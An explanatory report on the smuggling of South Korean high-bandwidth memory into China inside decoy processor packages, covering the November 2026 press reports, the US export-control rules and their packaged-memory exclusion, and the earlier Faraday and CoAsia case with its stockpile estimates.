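# Responses to the November 2026 reports of high-bandwidth memory smuggled from South Korea to China

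## What the November 2026 reports said

On 2 November 2026, the US technology news site The Information reported in *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* that smugglers have been moving South Korean memory chips into China by packaging them with cheap processors. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make the chips, replied that they comply with export rules. The United States issued a new export rule on 19 November, but the public record up to 6 December 2026 contains no measure from Washington or Seoul aimed specifically at memory packaged in this way. Officials may have acted without making it public.

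### The memory and the shortage

The November reports concern HBM3E, a generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made in stacks, each consisting of several memory dies (thin pieces of silicon that hold the data) piled on a base die and connected. An HBM3E stack has an unusually wide connection to the processor, with more than a thousand wires, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a primer by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It can therefore deliver far more data per second than any other type of memory, even though no single wire is especially fast. Wires that dense cannot run far, so chipmakers mount the stacks beside the processor in a single component called the package.

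AI chips need high-bandwidth memory because running a large model means repeatedly reading its parameters, the billions of numbers fixed in training, and the processor sits idle while it waits for them. Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, announced its Ascend 950DT AI chip in September 2025 with 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The Chinese news site 观察者网 repeated these figures in *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. At that bandwidth, the processor could read its entire memory about 28 times a second. No single memory stack reaches those figures, so designers place several around each processor.

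The number of HBM stacks in each AI chip varies. A reporter for the South Korean daily Herald Business, 서 (2026), in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*, put the usual number at six to eight. SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, a forum repost of SemiAnalysis research from April 2025, gives a consistent estimate of 13 million stacks for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C packages, or about eight each. The generation of HBM also matters. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an analysis of the US controls, said that a company stuck with older HBM makes an inferior product however fast its processors are.

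Very few companies can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI Frontiers attributed 97% of HBM wafer production to SK hynix, Samsung and the US firm Micron. Samsung and SK hynix together hold over 80% of the world market. Huawei used to buy HBM from these companies, especially Samsung, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS of the December 2024 rule that blocked direct sales to China.

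SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese buyers had amassed the 13 million stacks largely by ordering before the ban took effect, with some 7 million of them bought in the month between its announcement and its enforcement. That stock will run down, and China has been slow to replace it with domestic production. Wccftech's *China CXMT Ships Out Pivotal HBM3 Samples to Huawei* reported that CXMT, the country's main memory maker, had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. The company was aiming for HBM3E by 2027, around the time the rest of the industry expected to have moved on to HBM4. US sanctions also keep CXMT from buying the tools for HBM production, and by July 2026 it was turning to a custom memory design instead, according to Sohail (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*.

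Huawei has its own HBM technology and announced that its 950DT chip would use it. On 26 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company had developed a next-generation version with twice the data-pin density of the products Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. 최 (2026) relayed the story in South Korea in *中화웨이, '데이터 핀 밀도 2배' 차세대 HBM 기술 개발...삼성·하이닉스 추격*. The report was about design, but China's problem is getting enough HBM. Its domestic output remains tiny, as 서 noted, and buyers everywhere are competing for the same HBM stacks. Micron's chief executive said in June 2026 that he expected memory supply to stay tight beyond 2027.

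The shortage showed in prices well before The Information's article. On 10 September, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter who said that Huawei, its Beijing rival Cambricon and others had sharply raised AI processor prices as HBM costs soared. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, put Huawei's asking price for a 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,255), 20% to 50% above its quote two months earlier. Prices also rose for cards already on sale, including the 910C, which went from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had released no information about price rises and that investors should not trust market rumours.

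AsiaAI.FYI's newsletter *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), drawing on a Taiwanese report, added that Chinese chip companies were increasingly turning to grey markets and paying several times what international buyers pay for HBM. The claim is second-hand, but it was published almost two months before the smuggling story and is consistent with it.

### The route through Hong Kong

The Information's reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know Huawei's supply chain. The fullest retelling in English is *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026), on the technology site The Next Web.

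The account centres on a smuggler who runs a chip design firm. The firm looks legitimate on paper, but its processors are so weak that no data centre would buy them. They serve as decoys that give the firm a reason to order top-grade HBM in large quantities. Contractors known as packaging firms, which assemble chips designed and made by others, then join the memory to the decoy processors in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. The finished packages go to Hong Kong, declared as processors, and couriers take them across the border. Workshops on the mainland recover the memory and throw the processors away, ruining many memory stacks in the process.

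Whether the exports are legal depends on how US rules classify the package. HBM shipped to China on its own needs a licence, but HBM packaged with a processor can fall outside the memory control if processing is the package's dominant function. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* described the packages as legal exports. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* was more doubtful, with reason, because it is hard to argue that processing is the main function of a package whose buyer wants only the memory.

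The early part of the route also looks like ordinary business. Wang (2026), in *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging*, reported in July that a growing share of South Korea's chip exports goes to Taiwan because packaging firms there, led by TSMC, join Korean HBM to other companies' AI processors. A shipment of HBM from South Korea to a Taiwanese packaging firm would raise no suspicion by itself. The processor it is to be joined to would reveal the scheme, but a memory maker or customs officer might never check that.

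Black-market dealers in China also strip HBM from old Nvidia processors and buy surplus from chipmakers that have cancelled projects or cut their orders, according to TecStudio's *Huawei empurra clientes ao mercado negro ao pedir que consigam própria memória* (2026), a Brazilian account drawn from another outlet's summary. Even a complete stop to the decoy packages would therefore leave some supply, though nobody has published figures on how much comes from each source.

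### What a stack now costs

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E sold for about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At six to eight stacks per chip, the memory for one AI chip would cost about $24,000 to $32,000. If "several hundred" meant $500, the same memory would have cost $3,000 to $4,000 the year before.

Even the lower of the new figures is nearly two thirds of Huawei's September asking price for a complete 950DT card. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because Huawei announced that card with its own memory, and the asking price doesn't show what Huawei pays for other companies' memory. But the new prices do explain why smugglers put up with so much breakage. If half the stacks in a shipment were ruined, the rest would still bring in $2,000 for every stack sent, several times the full price a year earlier.

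### Huawei and its customers

The buyers of the smuggled memory are mainly Huawei's customers. According to people familiar with the supply chain, Huawei has asked some customers ordering AI chips to find the HBM themselves, and has told some customers to expect Samsung and SK hynix memory in its Ascend 960DT chip. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in early 2027 and says it will double the performance of the company's existing products.

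The retellings differ on how much Korean memory the 960DT will carry. Stan wrote that the chip will run "largely" on it. The two Korean accounts, by 서 and by 한 (2026), in *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, describe the Korean share as considerable, a weaker claim that would leave more room for Chinese memory. Either version fits poorly with Huawei's public emphasis on its own HBM. Most likely, Huawei can make or commission some of the HBM it needs but nowhere near all of it.

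Huawei is reported only to have asked its customers to obtain the memory. Some outlets went further, and TecStudio described the company as pushing customers to the black market. It is hard to see where else most of them could get the memory, since direct sales to China are closed off and domestic output is so small, but that is an inference, and Huawei is not on record as saying it. The arrangement does suit Huawei, since it moves the cost and legal risk of buying the memory onto its customers.

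### How strong the evidence is

By 4 November at least six other outlets had carried the story in English, Korean and Portuguese, but together they amount to one source. Tom's Hardware and the Korean dailies retold the same interviews, and Stan said that The Next Web had not independently verified the report. Nearly all of the outlets gave the $4,000 price, which in each case came from the same broker, a dealer in his or her twenties with a commercial interest in the price of HBM.

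TechRadar made the sharpest criticism, saying that the account relies on anonymous dealers and comes with "no shipment volumes, seizures, company names, or failure-rate figures". The coverage names neither the design firm nor the packaging firms, so an outsider cannot check customs records or ask the companies to respond. The Information itself said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear.

Some parts of the story are better supported than others, however. The description of the route comes from a man who says he runs it, which is good evidence that somebody does this but poor evidence of how many others do. The claim that the technique is catching on rests largely on what people in the trade say about their competitors. The shortage has the firmest support, because Reuters had reported it from separate sources in September. Teardowns have found Samsung and SK hynix memory inside Huawei's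 910C, but they cannot establish how it got there, because stacks bought before the ban would look the same.

Smuggling can be roughly measured when there is more evidence. For finished AI chips, *Chip smuggling*, a study by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The group acknowledged that it was unsure how much smuggling goes undetected. There is no estimate for HBM in decoy packages, and the November reports are consistent with a trade that supplies enough for a few hundred AI chips or many thousands.

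The two memory makers are at risk even though the scale of the smuggling is uncertain. The Information pointed out that they could come under US scrutiny if their memory turned up in Chinese AI chips, even if they had never sold it to China. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, has already faced such scrutiny. In 2024 a chip it had made turned up in a Huawei product, the US government opened an investigation, and Washington later ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China.

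One smuggler who had been ordering memory from South Korea told the reporters that several other dealers were now using the same route, and that this made all of them easier to catch. He expected South Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement, and he planned to sell most of his stake in the company in 2027.

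## The US rule of December 2024 on memory sold alone and inside packages

Whether that smuggler has broken US law depends on a control that took effect on 2 December 2024. The control is part of *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the limits on HBM.

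### Why memory joined the control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI processors in October 2022, under entry 3A090 of its control list. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redrew the limits a year later, because some chips outside them could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The entry still did not cover memory. A Chinese company that could no longer buy Nvidia's best processors could design its own and import the high-bandwidth memory to go beside them.

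BIS said it acted in 2024 because China's home-grown AI chips relied on imported HBM, so cutting off the memory would slow China's efforts to make them. A stack pried out of a decoy package and fitted to a Huawei processor gives a Chinese AI chip the memory BIS was trying to cut off.

The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS chose this measure over bandwidth alone because a chip designer could stay under a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. The paragraph also covers memory that departs from the industry's HBM standard if its bandwidth density is above the limit. Every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the limit.

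Exporters need a licence to send such memory to Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or to transfer it between users in those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will refuse a licence when the recipient has its headquarters in China, and approve one when the recipient is, for example, a foreign company's factory there. In January, BIS (2026) agreed to consider some finished AI chips for China case by case if their total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is about the bandwidth of five HBM3E stacks. A Chinese company may now get a licence for a processor with that much memory attached, but has almost no chance of getting one for a single stack on its own.

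*§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lets companies from the United States and a list of allied countries ship older HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging firms in China without a licence. Only the designer of the finished chip may buy the memory, distributors may not handle it, and the finished chip must stay under the limits for AI processors. A packaging firm from outside the allied countries must return the finished packages to the exporter, who checks the number of stacks in them against the number sent. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy or report it to BIS within 60 days. BIS was evidently worried about memory disappearing at packaging firms, but the count ends with the finished package, and the smugglers take the memory out after that.

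### How the rule reaches South Korea

HBM can go from a South Korean factory to a Chinese buyer without entering the United States, but BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies US export law to a product made abroad if the product, or the major equipment of the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. The rule has several versions, each for particular goods, destinations or buyers. The version for advanced computing applies to goods in entry 3A090, and BIS extended it to HBM by adding 3A090.c.

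Nearly all chips would meet the equipment test. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that US tools are so common in chip plants that exporters should presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one of them. It drew that conclusion for a different version of the rule, on chipmaking equipment, but the finding is about chip plants in general. BIS also counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of a chip's production, so US tools at a packaging firm count too. For some chipmaking equipment, BIS exempted exporters in countries with comparable controls of their own, but it made no such exception for HBM.

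If a decoy package made in Taiwan falls outside 3A090 altogether, the advanced-computing version doesn't apply to it, and BIS needs some other ground for authority over the shipment. A package's classification can therefore decide whether US export law applies at all, as well as whether the exporter needs a licence.

### The packaged-memory exclusion

The smugglers rely on a technical note to 3A090.c, which excludes from the control "co-packaged integrated circuits" that contain both HBM and a logic chip, "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". A logic chip computes or controls instead of storing data. The two must share a package, so the exclusion does not cover a stack that is only shipped in the same box as a processor. The note sets no minimum speed or price for the logic chip, so a decoy processor easily meets this part of the test. The processor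 and memory must also meet the "dominant function" condition, but BIS did not define that term or set a numerical threshold for it.

The next sentence of the note restores control over HBM "permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface" if that circuit also has a physical layer, the circuitry that sends signals over the wires. As AI Frontiers explained, the base die under each stack is itself a logic chip. Without this sentence, a seller could therefore have described any bare stack as memory packaged with logic.

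That sentence would probably also cover a decoy that only passed data in and out of the memory, at least if the bond between the two counted as permanent. A decoy that runs programs, however slowly, could more plausibly be called a processor. That may be why the smuggler's firm designs real chips instead of attaching the memory to a cheap controller.

An exporter whose package falls outside 3A090.c still has to check it against paragraphs a and b of the same entry, which are based on the processor's performance. BIS explained that it was concerned about HBM exported on its own, and that once the memory was part of a larger product, the controls on that product were enough. This reasoning assumes that the memory will stay in the package. On that assumption it is sensible for an ordinary AI chip, since a processor strong enough to make good use of the memory is likely to need a licence itself.

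The wording has stayed the same through several amendments. A correction in February 2025 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the whole entry with both sentences unchanged. In April 2026 the bureau amended the entry again, but only to move a deadline in a note about processors from 13 April to 31 December. TechRadar still quoted the exclusion as current on 3 November 2026. The effect of the rule of 19 November on packaged memory is a separate question.

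### One stack and one decoy in numbers

SK hynix rates its HBM3E at up to 1,180 gigabytes per second, and a stack measures about 11 millimetres on each side, or 121 square millimetres. Its memory bandwidth density is therefore:

1,180 ÷ 121 ≈ 9.8 GB/s per mm²

This is nearly five times the control threshold of 2 and about three times the ceiling for the licence exception, so a small error in the stack's area would not change whether it is controlled. A Chinese company that ordered the stack openly would need a licence that BIS would almost certainly refuse.

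For processors, BIS uses a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP). AI calculations consist largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The formula counts each of these steps as two operations and gives more weight to longer numbers:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × length of the numbers in bits

A chip's score is the total for all its processing units, calculated at whichever number length gives the highest result. A chip that can do 300 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, enough to fall under 3A090.a. Chips that score from 1,600 up to 4,800 can also fall under paragraph a or b if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Neither paragraph applies to chips that score below 1,600.

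The November reports gave no specifications for the decoy processor. If it could do 5 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP would be 2 × 5 × 8, or 80, a twentieth of the lowest threshold in the processor controls. The designer could make it almost twenty times as fast and still stay below that threshold.

Under the technical note, exporters calculate the memory bandwidth density of a stack inside a package by dividing the bandwidth of the packaged device by the area of the package. If the packaging firm mounts one HBM3E stack and the decoy on a package measuring 30 by 30 millimetres, the density is 1,180 ÷ 900, or about 1.3, which is below the threshold. A second stack on the same package would raise the density to 2.6, above the threshold, but a larger package would lower it again.

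On a literal reading, a smuggler who used a large enough package would not need the exclusion, because the package would never have met the definition in 3A090.c. BIS could reply that a stack made to be lifted off is the item really being exported, so the stack's own area should be used. BIS guarded against designers who use many small stacks, but its explanation of the rule doesn't discuss a dense stack on a large, mostly empty base. No BIS statement on this point is known as of 6 December 2026, and the press has focused on the dominant function.

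### Is processing the dominant function?

For a package that exceeds the threshold, the exporter has to rely on the exclusion. The case for the smugglers begins with the wording of its condition, which concerns what the packaged circuit does. When someone switches the package on, the processor runs programs and the memory holds their data, as in every AI chip. The condition does not mention the price of the parts or the buyer's plans.

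A test based on value would also cause trouble for legitimate products. AI Frontiers put HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip, so if products were classified by their more valuable part, some ordinary AI processors would come close to counting as memory. BIS also knew that HBM might go into harmless goods. Citing consumer electronics, it included a temporary licence in the 2024 rule that allowed the memory to be used anywhere in the world once it was part of another product, unless that product was itself on a list of controlled items. BIS wrote numerical limits for bandwidth density and TPP in the same entry, so it could have set a minimum amount of processing if it had wanted one.

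However, the word "dominant" implies that a working processor alone is not enough for the exclusion to apply. If it were, BIS could have excluded all packages containing HBM and logic. The sentence about control interfaces supports this reading, since it requires exporters to consider what the logic chip is for, not just whether there is one.

The ratio of processing power to memory bandwidth may be better evidence of a package's purpose than the value of its parts, on which TechRadar based its doubts. The finished chips that BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider for export to China can have a TPP of just under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of just under 6,500 gigabytes per second, or about 3.2 points of TPP for each gigabyte per second. The decoy in the example has about 0.07, nearly fifty times less, and it would be hard to explain why so slow a chip needed so much fast memory. Some legitimate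 chips also need a great deal of bandwidth for little arithmetic, so the ratio alone is not proof. But it makes a strong case that the package's main function is to carry memory when nobody wants to buy the processor and a workshop is waiting to remove it.

That is the better reading of the rule, but BIS would have to persuade a court of it. In its 2024 explanation, BIS itself stressed memory exported alone, and SemiAnalysis, quoted by TechRadar, understood the ban as applying specifically to raw HBM. A defendant could reasonably argue that a company should not be punished for relying on a term that BIS had left undefined. BIS is not known to have published any guidance on the term.

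### Hong Kong

The packages go first to Hong Kong, which US export law once treated as a separate destination. In December 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still writing separate licence requirements for Hong Kong (BIS 2014). In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, President Trump ordered an end to its separate treatment, saying it was no longer sufficiently autonomous. BIS removed it as a separate destination that December. In a January 2025 rule, which it corrected a month later, BIS included Hong Kong and Macau in its description of China.

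A package that needs a licence for Shenzhen therefore needs one for Hong Kong, and an exporter who ships it to Hong Kong without one has broken the rule before any courier reaches the mainland border. How the packages cross that border can still be useful evidence. According to TechRadar, they cross in luggage, car boots and commuters' bags. This is an odd way to move ordinary processors that their owner believes to be legal, though couriers might do it to avoid Chinese customs duties.

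### Who the buyer is and what the exporter knows

A package that passes both numerical tests and qualifies for the exclusion can still be illegal to export, because some US controls depend on the buyer or the intended use rather than the product's technical classification. Tom's Hardware was therefore too broad in calling such a package a legal export.

The first of these controls can apply before the memory is packaged. A memory maker doesn't normally need a US licence to send HBM to a packaging firm in Taiwan or Southeast Asia. Under the 2024 rule, it does need one if it knows that the memory is for a company headquartered in China, or with a parent company there, wherever the memory is delivered. BIS confirmed in June 2026 guidance that a matching requirement for AI processors remained in force, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If the smuggler's unnamed design firm turned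 out to have a Chinese parent, a supplier who knew this would have needed a licence for the bare stacks, even though they were to be packaged later.

The smugglers face broader restrictions if Huawei is involved. Huawei has been on the Entity List, the US register of foreign companies that need special permission to receive certain goods, since 2019. It is also subject to a special version of the foreign direct product rule, under which exporters need a licence for many foreign-made products if they know that Huawei is a party to the deal, or that the product will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. The product must have the required connection to US technology, but it doesn't have to be an AI chip or HBM as 3A090 defines them.

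This could cover a decoy package that falls outside 3A090. According to Stan, Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves, so Huawei's name may not appear on the purchase order. That doesn't exempt an exporter who knows the memory is going into a Huawei processor. BIS wrote the same two-part test into the 2024 rule for another group of listed companies. The part about what the product goes into would have little purpose if a middleman's order were enough to avoid it.

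The rules for companies that Huawei owns have been less settled. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to the affiliates of some listed companies, then suspended it. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. Exporters of memory that Huawei itself builds into its chips face the restriction whether or not the suspension ends.

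These controls depend heavily on what an exporter knows, which in US export law includes what it has reason to know. An exporter therefore cannot avoid liability by declining to ask. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances that suggest a forbidden buyer or use, and an exporter who sees one must look into it before going ahead. The 2024 rule added red flags for orders whose final user is unclear and for factories that make only simple chips but order advanced chipmaking equipment. An order for top-grade HBM to go with a processor that could hardly use it is a similar mismatch, though BIS did not list it.

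The existing warning about HBM applies to chips that have this memory and more than 50 billion transistors, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about customers who pass off powerful processors as weak ones. In January 2025 BIS described customers who misstate a chip's performance and buyers who hide behind shell companies, and it added a presumption that advanced logic chips are AI chips unless their makers or packagers show otherwise. But a decoy processor really is weak, so its designer can give the packaging firm an honest data sheet and mislead it only about what will happen to the memory.

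The law may therefore treat the people along the route differently, depending on what they knew. The smuggler knows where the memory is going and has the weakest defence. A packaging firm that received repeated orders for expensive memory and worthless processors would have reason to ask questions. Samsung or SK hynix might have seen nothing unusual. AI Frontiers described packaged memory as a gap in the controls, but also wanted BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules by using it. These positions are compatible because the same export can be lawful for a company that suspects nothing and unlawful for one that knows Huawei is involved.

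The legal argument for the packages is weakest once a workshop removes the memory. The memory is then a bare stack again, with a density of nearly 10, and no exclusion applies to it. The licence requirement in 3A090.c covers transfers within China, and BIS defines such a transfer as a change in an item's user or use inside the same country. A workshop that sells the stack to one of Huawei's customers without a licence is therefore very probably breaking US law, even if everyone before it complied. BIS has little power to enforce the rule in Shenzhen, so a case would more likely be against the smuggler or his suppliers abroad, and would depend on proof of what they knew.

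## The first packaged-memory case and its aftermath, April 2025 to October 2026

The method in the November 2026 reports was at least eighteen months old. On 16 April 2025, SemiAnalysis published *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a study of a Huawei computing system built from 384 Ascend 910C chips. In a short passage on Huawei's memory supply, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that high-bandwidth memory was still reaching China despite the ban, packaged with cheap logic chips. They named the companies involved, which the November reports did not.

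### The route through Taiwan

By their account, the memory came from Samsung through CoAsia Electronics, its sole HBM distributor in Greater China. CoAsia supplied HBM2E stacks to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. Faraday had SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging firm, mount the memory with a cheap logic die made on an old 16-nanometre process. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could melt the solder and lift the memory off. HBM2E is two generations older than the HBM3E in the new reports, but Huawei used it in the 910C.

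Patel and colleagues called the shipments "technically allowed", arguing that the ban covered only raw HBM and that US rules restricted finished chips according to their computing power. They did not discuss the condition that processing must be the package's dominant function. In a later report they described the same products as "non-functional chips". If that was literally true, the exclusion could hardly have applied, because processing cannot be the dominant function of a chip that cannot process anything. The exclusion would have been more likely to cover a slow die that worked. "Non-functional" may just have been loose wording, but the legality of the shipments could depend on whether the chips worked.

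Patel and colleagues' public evidence was a jump in CoAsia's revenue in early 2025, just after the controls took effect. The timing is suggestive, but a distributor's sales can rise for many reasons. Their more serious allegation was that the packages used weak, low-temperature solder so that the memory would come off easily. A company that expected its packages to stay whole would have little reason to use such solder. They stated this as a belief and gave no test result, though a laboratory could have checked it on a single package.

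The smuggler in the November reports runs his own design firm, so he knows what the processor is for. But Faraday takes orders from outside customers, and one of them could have misled it about what would happen to the memory. If the solder allegation were true, it would be much harder to believe that Faraday was misled.

### Faraday's denial

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

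The Information's sources describe workshops in Shenzhen doing this. Wang was right that it is difficult, since too much heat, or heat applied too quickly, can warp or crack a stack, according to a Korean report that TechRadar cited. But if the November account is right, his claim isn't true of HBM in general.

That doesn't prove anyone recovered memory from Faraday's packages. HBM was far cheaper in 2025, so a workshop could ruin fewer stacks before losing money. The trade would have made more sense then if the packages came apart easily, which is why the solder is so important to the case.

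The rest of the denial does not settle the main question. Faraday could have complied with the rules as it understood them and still have supplied memory that buyers later removed from the packages. The memory could also have reached Huawei through Faraday's customers, even if Faraday never dealt with Huawei itself. To settle the question, Faraday would have to show who bought the packages and what they used them for.

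### The official response

As of 6 December 2026, Samsung, Taiwan's authorities and BIS are not known to have made any public statement about the Faraday packages, and no penalty is known. They may have acted privately. SemiAnalysis says it disclosed the scheme privately in late January 2025, nearly three months before publishing, but has not said whom it told.

BIS left the packaged-memory exclusion unchanged in its February 2025 correction, a few weeks after that disclosure, but it may not have known about the scheme. It left the wording unchanged again in April 2026, which is harder to explain that way because the allegation had been public for a year by then.

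On 14 June 2025, two months after the SemiAnalysis report, Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its export control list. TechInsights' *Taiwan’s Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025) presented the move as bringing Taiwan's policy closer to that of the United States. No public evidence connects the move to Faraday. A list of named companies also works poorly against this kind of trade, because the buyer on the invoice may be an unknown middleman.

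In 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including staff of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, over illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. A case over packaged memory would be harder to bring, because prosecutors would first have to show that a working processor was really a way of carrying memory.

Samsung and SK hynix both said they had stopped doing business with Huawei after the US restrictions, according to a news story reposted on SemiWiki in October 2025. Their statements address direct sales, but Samsung's memory could still reach Huawei through a distributor's customers.

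### Whether the shipments stopped

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published on 8 September 2025, that revenue had returned to normal, which led them to believe the CoAsia and Faraday trade had ended. They credited their own private and public disclosures with ending it, but warned that HBM might still be reaching China from other sources.

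Faraday's accounts fit this version of events. Its revenue rose to NT$7,438 million in the first quarter of 2025, about two and a half times the previous quarter's figure, according to Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025). Gross profit rose by only 19%. The extra revenue of about NT$4,500 million therefore added only about NT$240 million in gross profit, a margin of roughly 5%, and Faraday's overall gross margin fell from about 43% to 20%.

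A company that buys expensive components and passes them on with a small mark-up would show this pattern. Those components could have been HBM or other parts that a customer asked Faraday to buy. The summary attributes the growth to mass production and advanced packaging, which fits either explanation. Faraday had also launched a "Fabless OSAT Service", in which it would arrange packaging for customers without owning a packaging plant.

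The surge was brief. Faraday (2025) reported third-quarter revenue of NT$3,236 million, 28% less than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about NT$4,500 million. By the autumn, revenue was only about 10% higher than before the surge, and the gross margin had recovered to 33%.

These figures support the view that a large, low-margin business passed through Faraday and then mostly ended. They cannot identify the goods or establish that exposure ended the business, which may have been a single large order that was filled. Revenue figures are also a poor guide to whether Chinese buyers had found another supplier, because they would not include a new design firm with no published accounts.

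### The stockpile

If SemiAnalysis's estimates are right, the Faraday trade was small compared with what China had bought before the ban. Patel and colleagues attributed 11.4 million of the firm's estimated 13 million stacks to direct supply by Samsung, including the 7 million from the month before the ban took effect. They attributed the rest to other suppliers and methods of shipment.

Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chipmakers, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. The US government and the press had signalled the controls for months, which gave everyone time to prepare. On these figures, Samsung sent more HBM to China in that one month than in all previous months combined.

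Patel and colleagues did not explain how they counted these totals. They credited the accompanying chart to SemiAnalysis itself, without saying whether the numbers came from customs data, Samsung's sales or people in the trade. Without a method, nobody can put an error range on a figure as specific as 11.4 million. Outlets that later repeated the estimate did not provide a second count.

It is also unclear whether the total of 13 million stacks includes the Faraday packages. In April, SemiAnalysis said that Huawei had built up these stacks before any ban. In September, it gave the same total but included "other providers and methods of shipment". If the total includes the packages, they can account for at most the 1.6 million stacks that Samsung did not supply directly, enough for about 200,000 Ascend 910C chips. If it does not, the estimate sets no upper limit on how many stacks the packages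 contained.

The September report also wrongly described the controls as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, when they covered HBM2E too. If HBM2E had been exempt, CoAsia's customers could have bought it bare and would have had no reason to pay for a decoy processor.

How long the stockpile would last mattered more to the smugglers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Even if every chip in both years had used eight stacks, as the 910C does, Huawei would have needed about 10.5 million stacks, leaving about 2.5 million in the stockpile. Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025. Purchases by other Chinese chip designers and losses in packaging might explain the difference.

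Their forecast for 2026 was even bleaker for Huawei. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. With unlimited memory, they thought, China's chip plants could support more than 5 million. The Chinese government seems to have seen the same problem. In trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to loosen the controls on HBM, and according to SemiAnalysis it did not ask for more access to TSMC or to chipmaking lithography machines.

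AI Frontiers was more optimistic about Chinese production, with a "best guess" of about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, mostly HBM3. It assumed eight stacks per chip and that 70% of the packaged chips would work:

7,000,000 × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000 AI chips

The article calls the units "dies", but its arithmetic works only if they are complete stacks. Its estimate is three and a half times SemiAnalysis's, and AI Frontiers stressed that the estimate was highly uncertain. Under either estimate, Chinese chipmakers would have far less memory than they could use, so a smuggler supplying even a few hundred thousand stacks would easily find buyers.

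### Korean memory in the Ascend 910C

The first physical evidence about Huawei's memory came out in October 2025. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, examined several samples of the 910C and found processor dies from TSMC and parts from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*, a summary of the same story, identified the memory as HBM2E and suggested that Huawei was using stockpiled parts.

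CoAsia allegedly supplied Faraday with the same type of memory, HBM2E, so the samples could have come from either source. But the SK hynix stacks show that Samsung's distributor was not Huawei's only supplier. The date of manufacture would be a better test for smuggling. If a future teardown found a Korean stack made after December 2024, it could not have come from the old stockpile.

### The January 2026 licensing change

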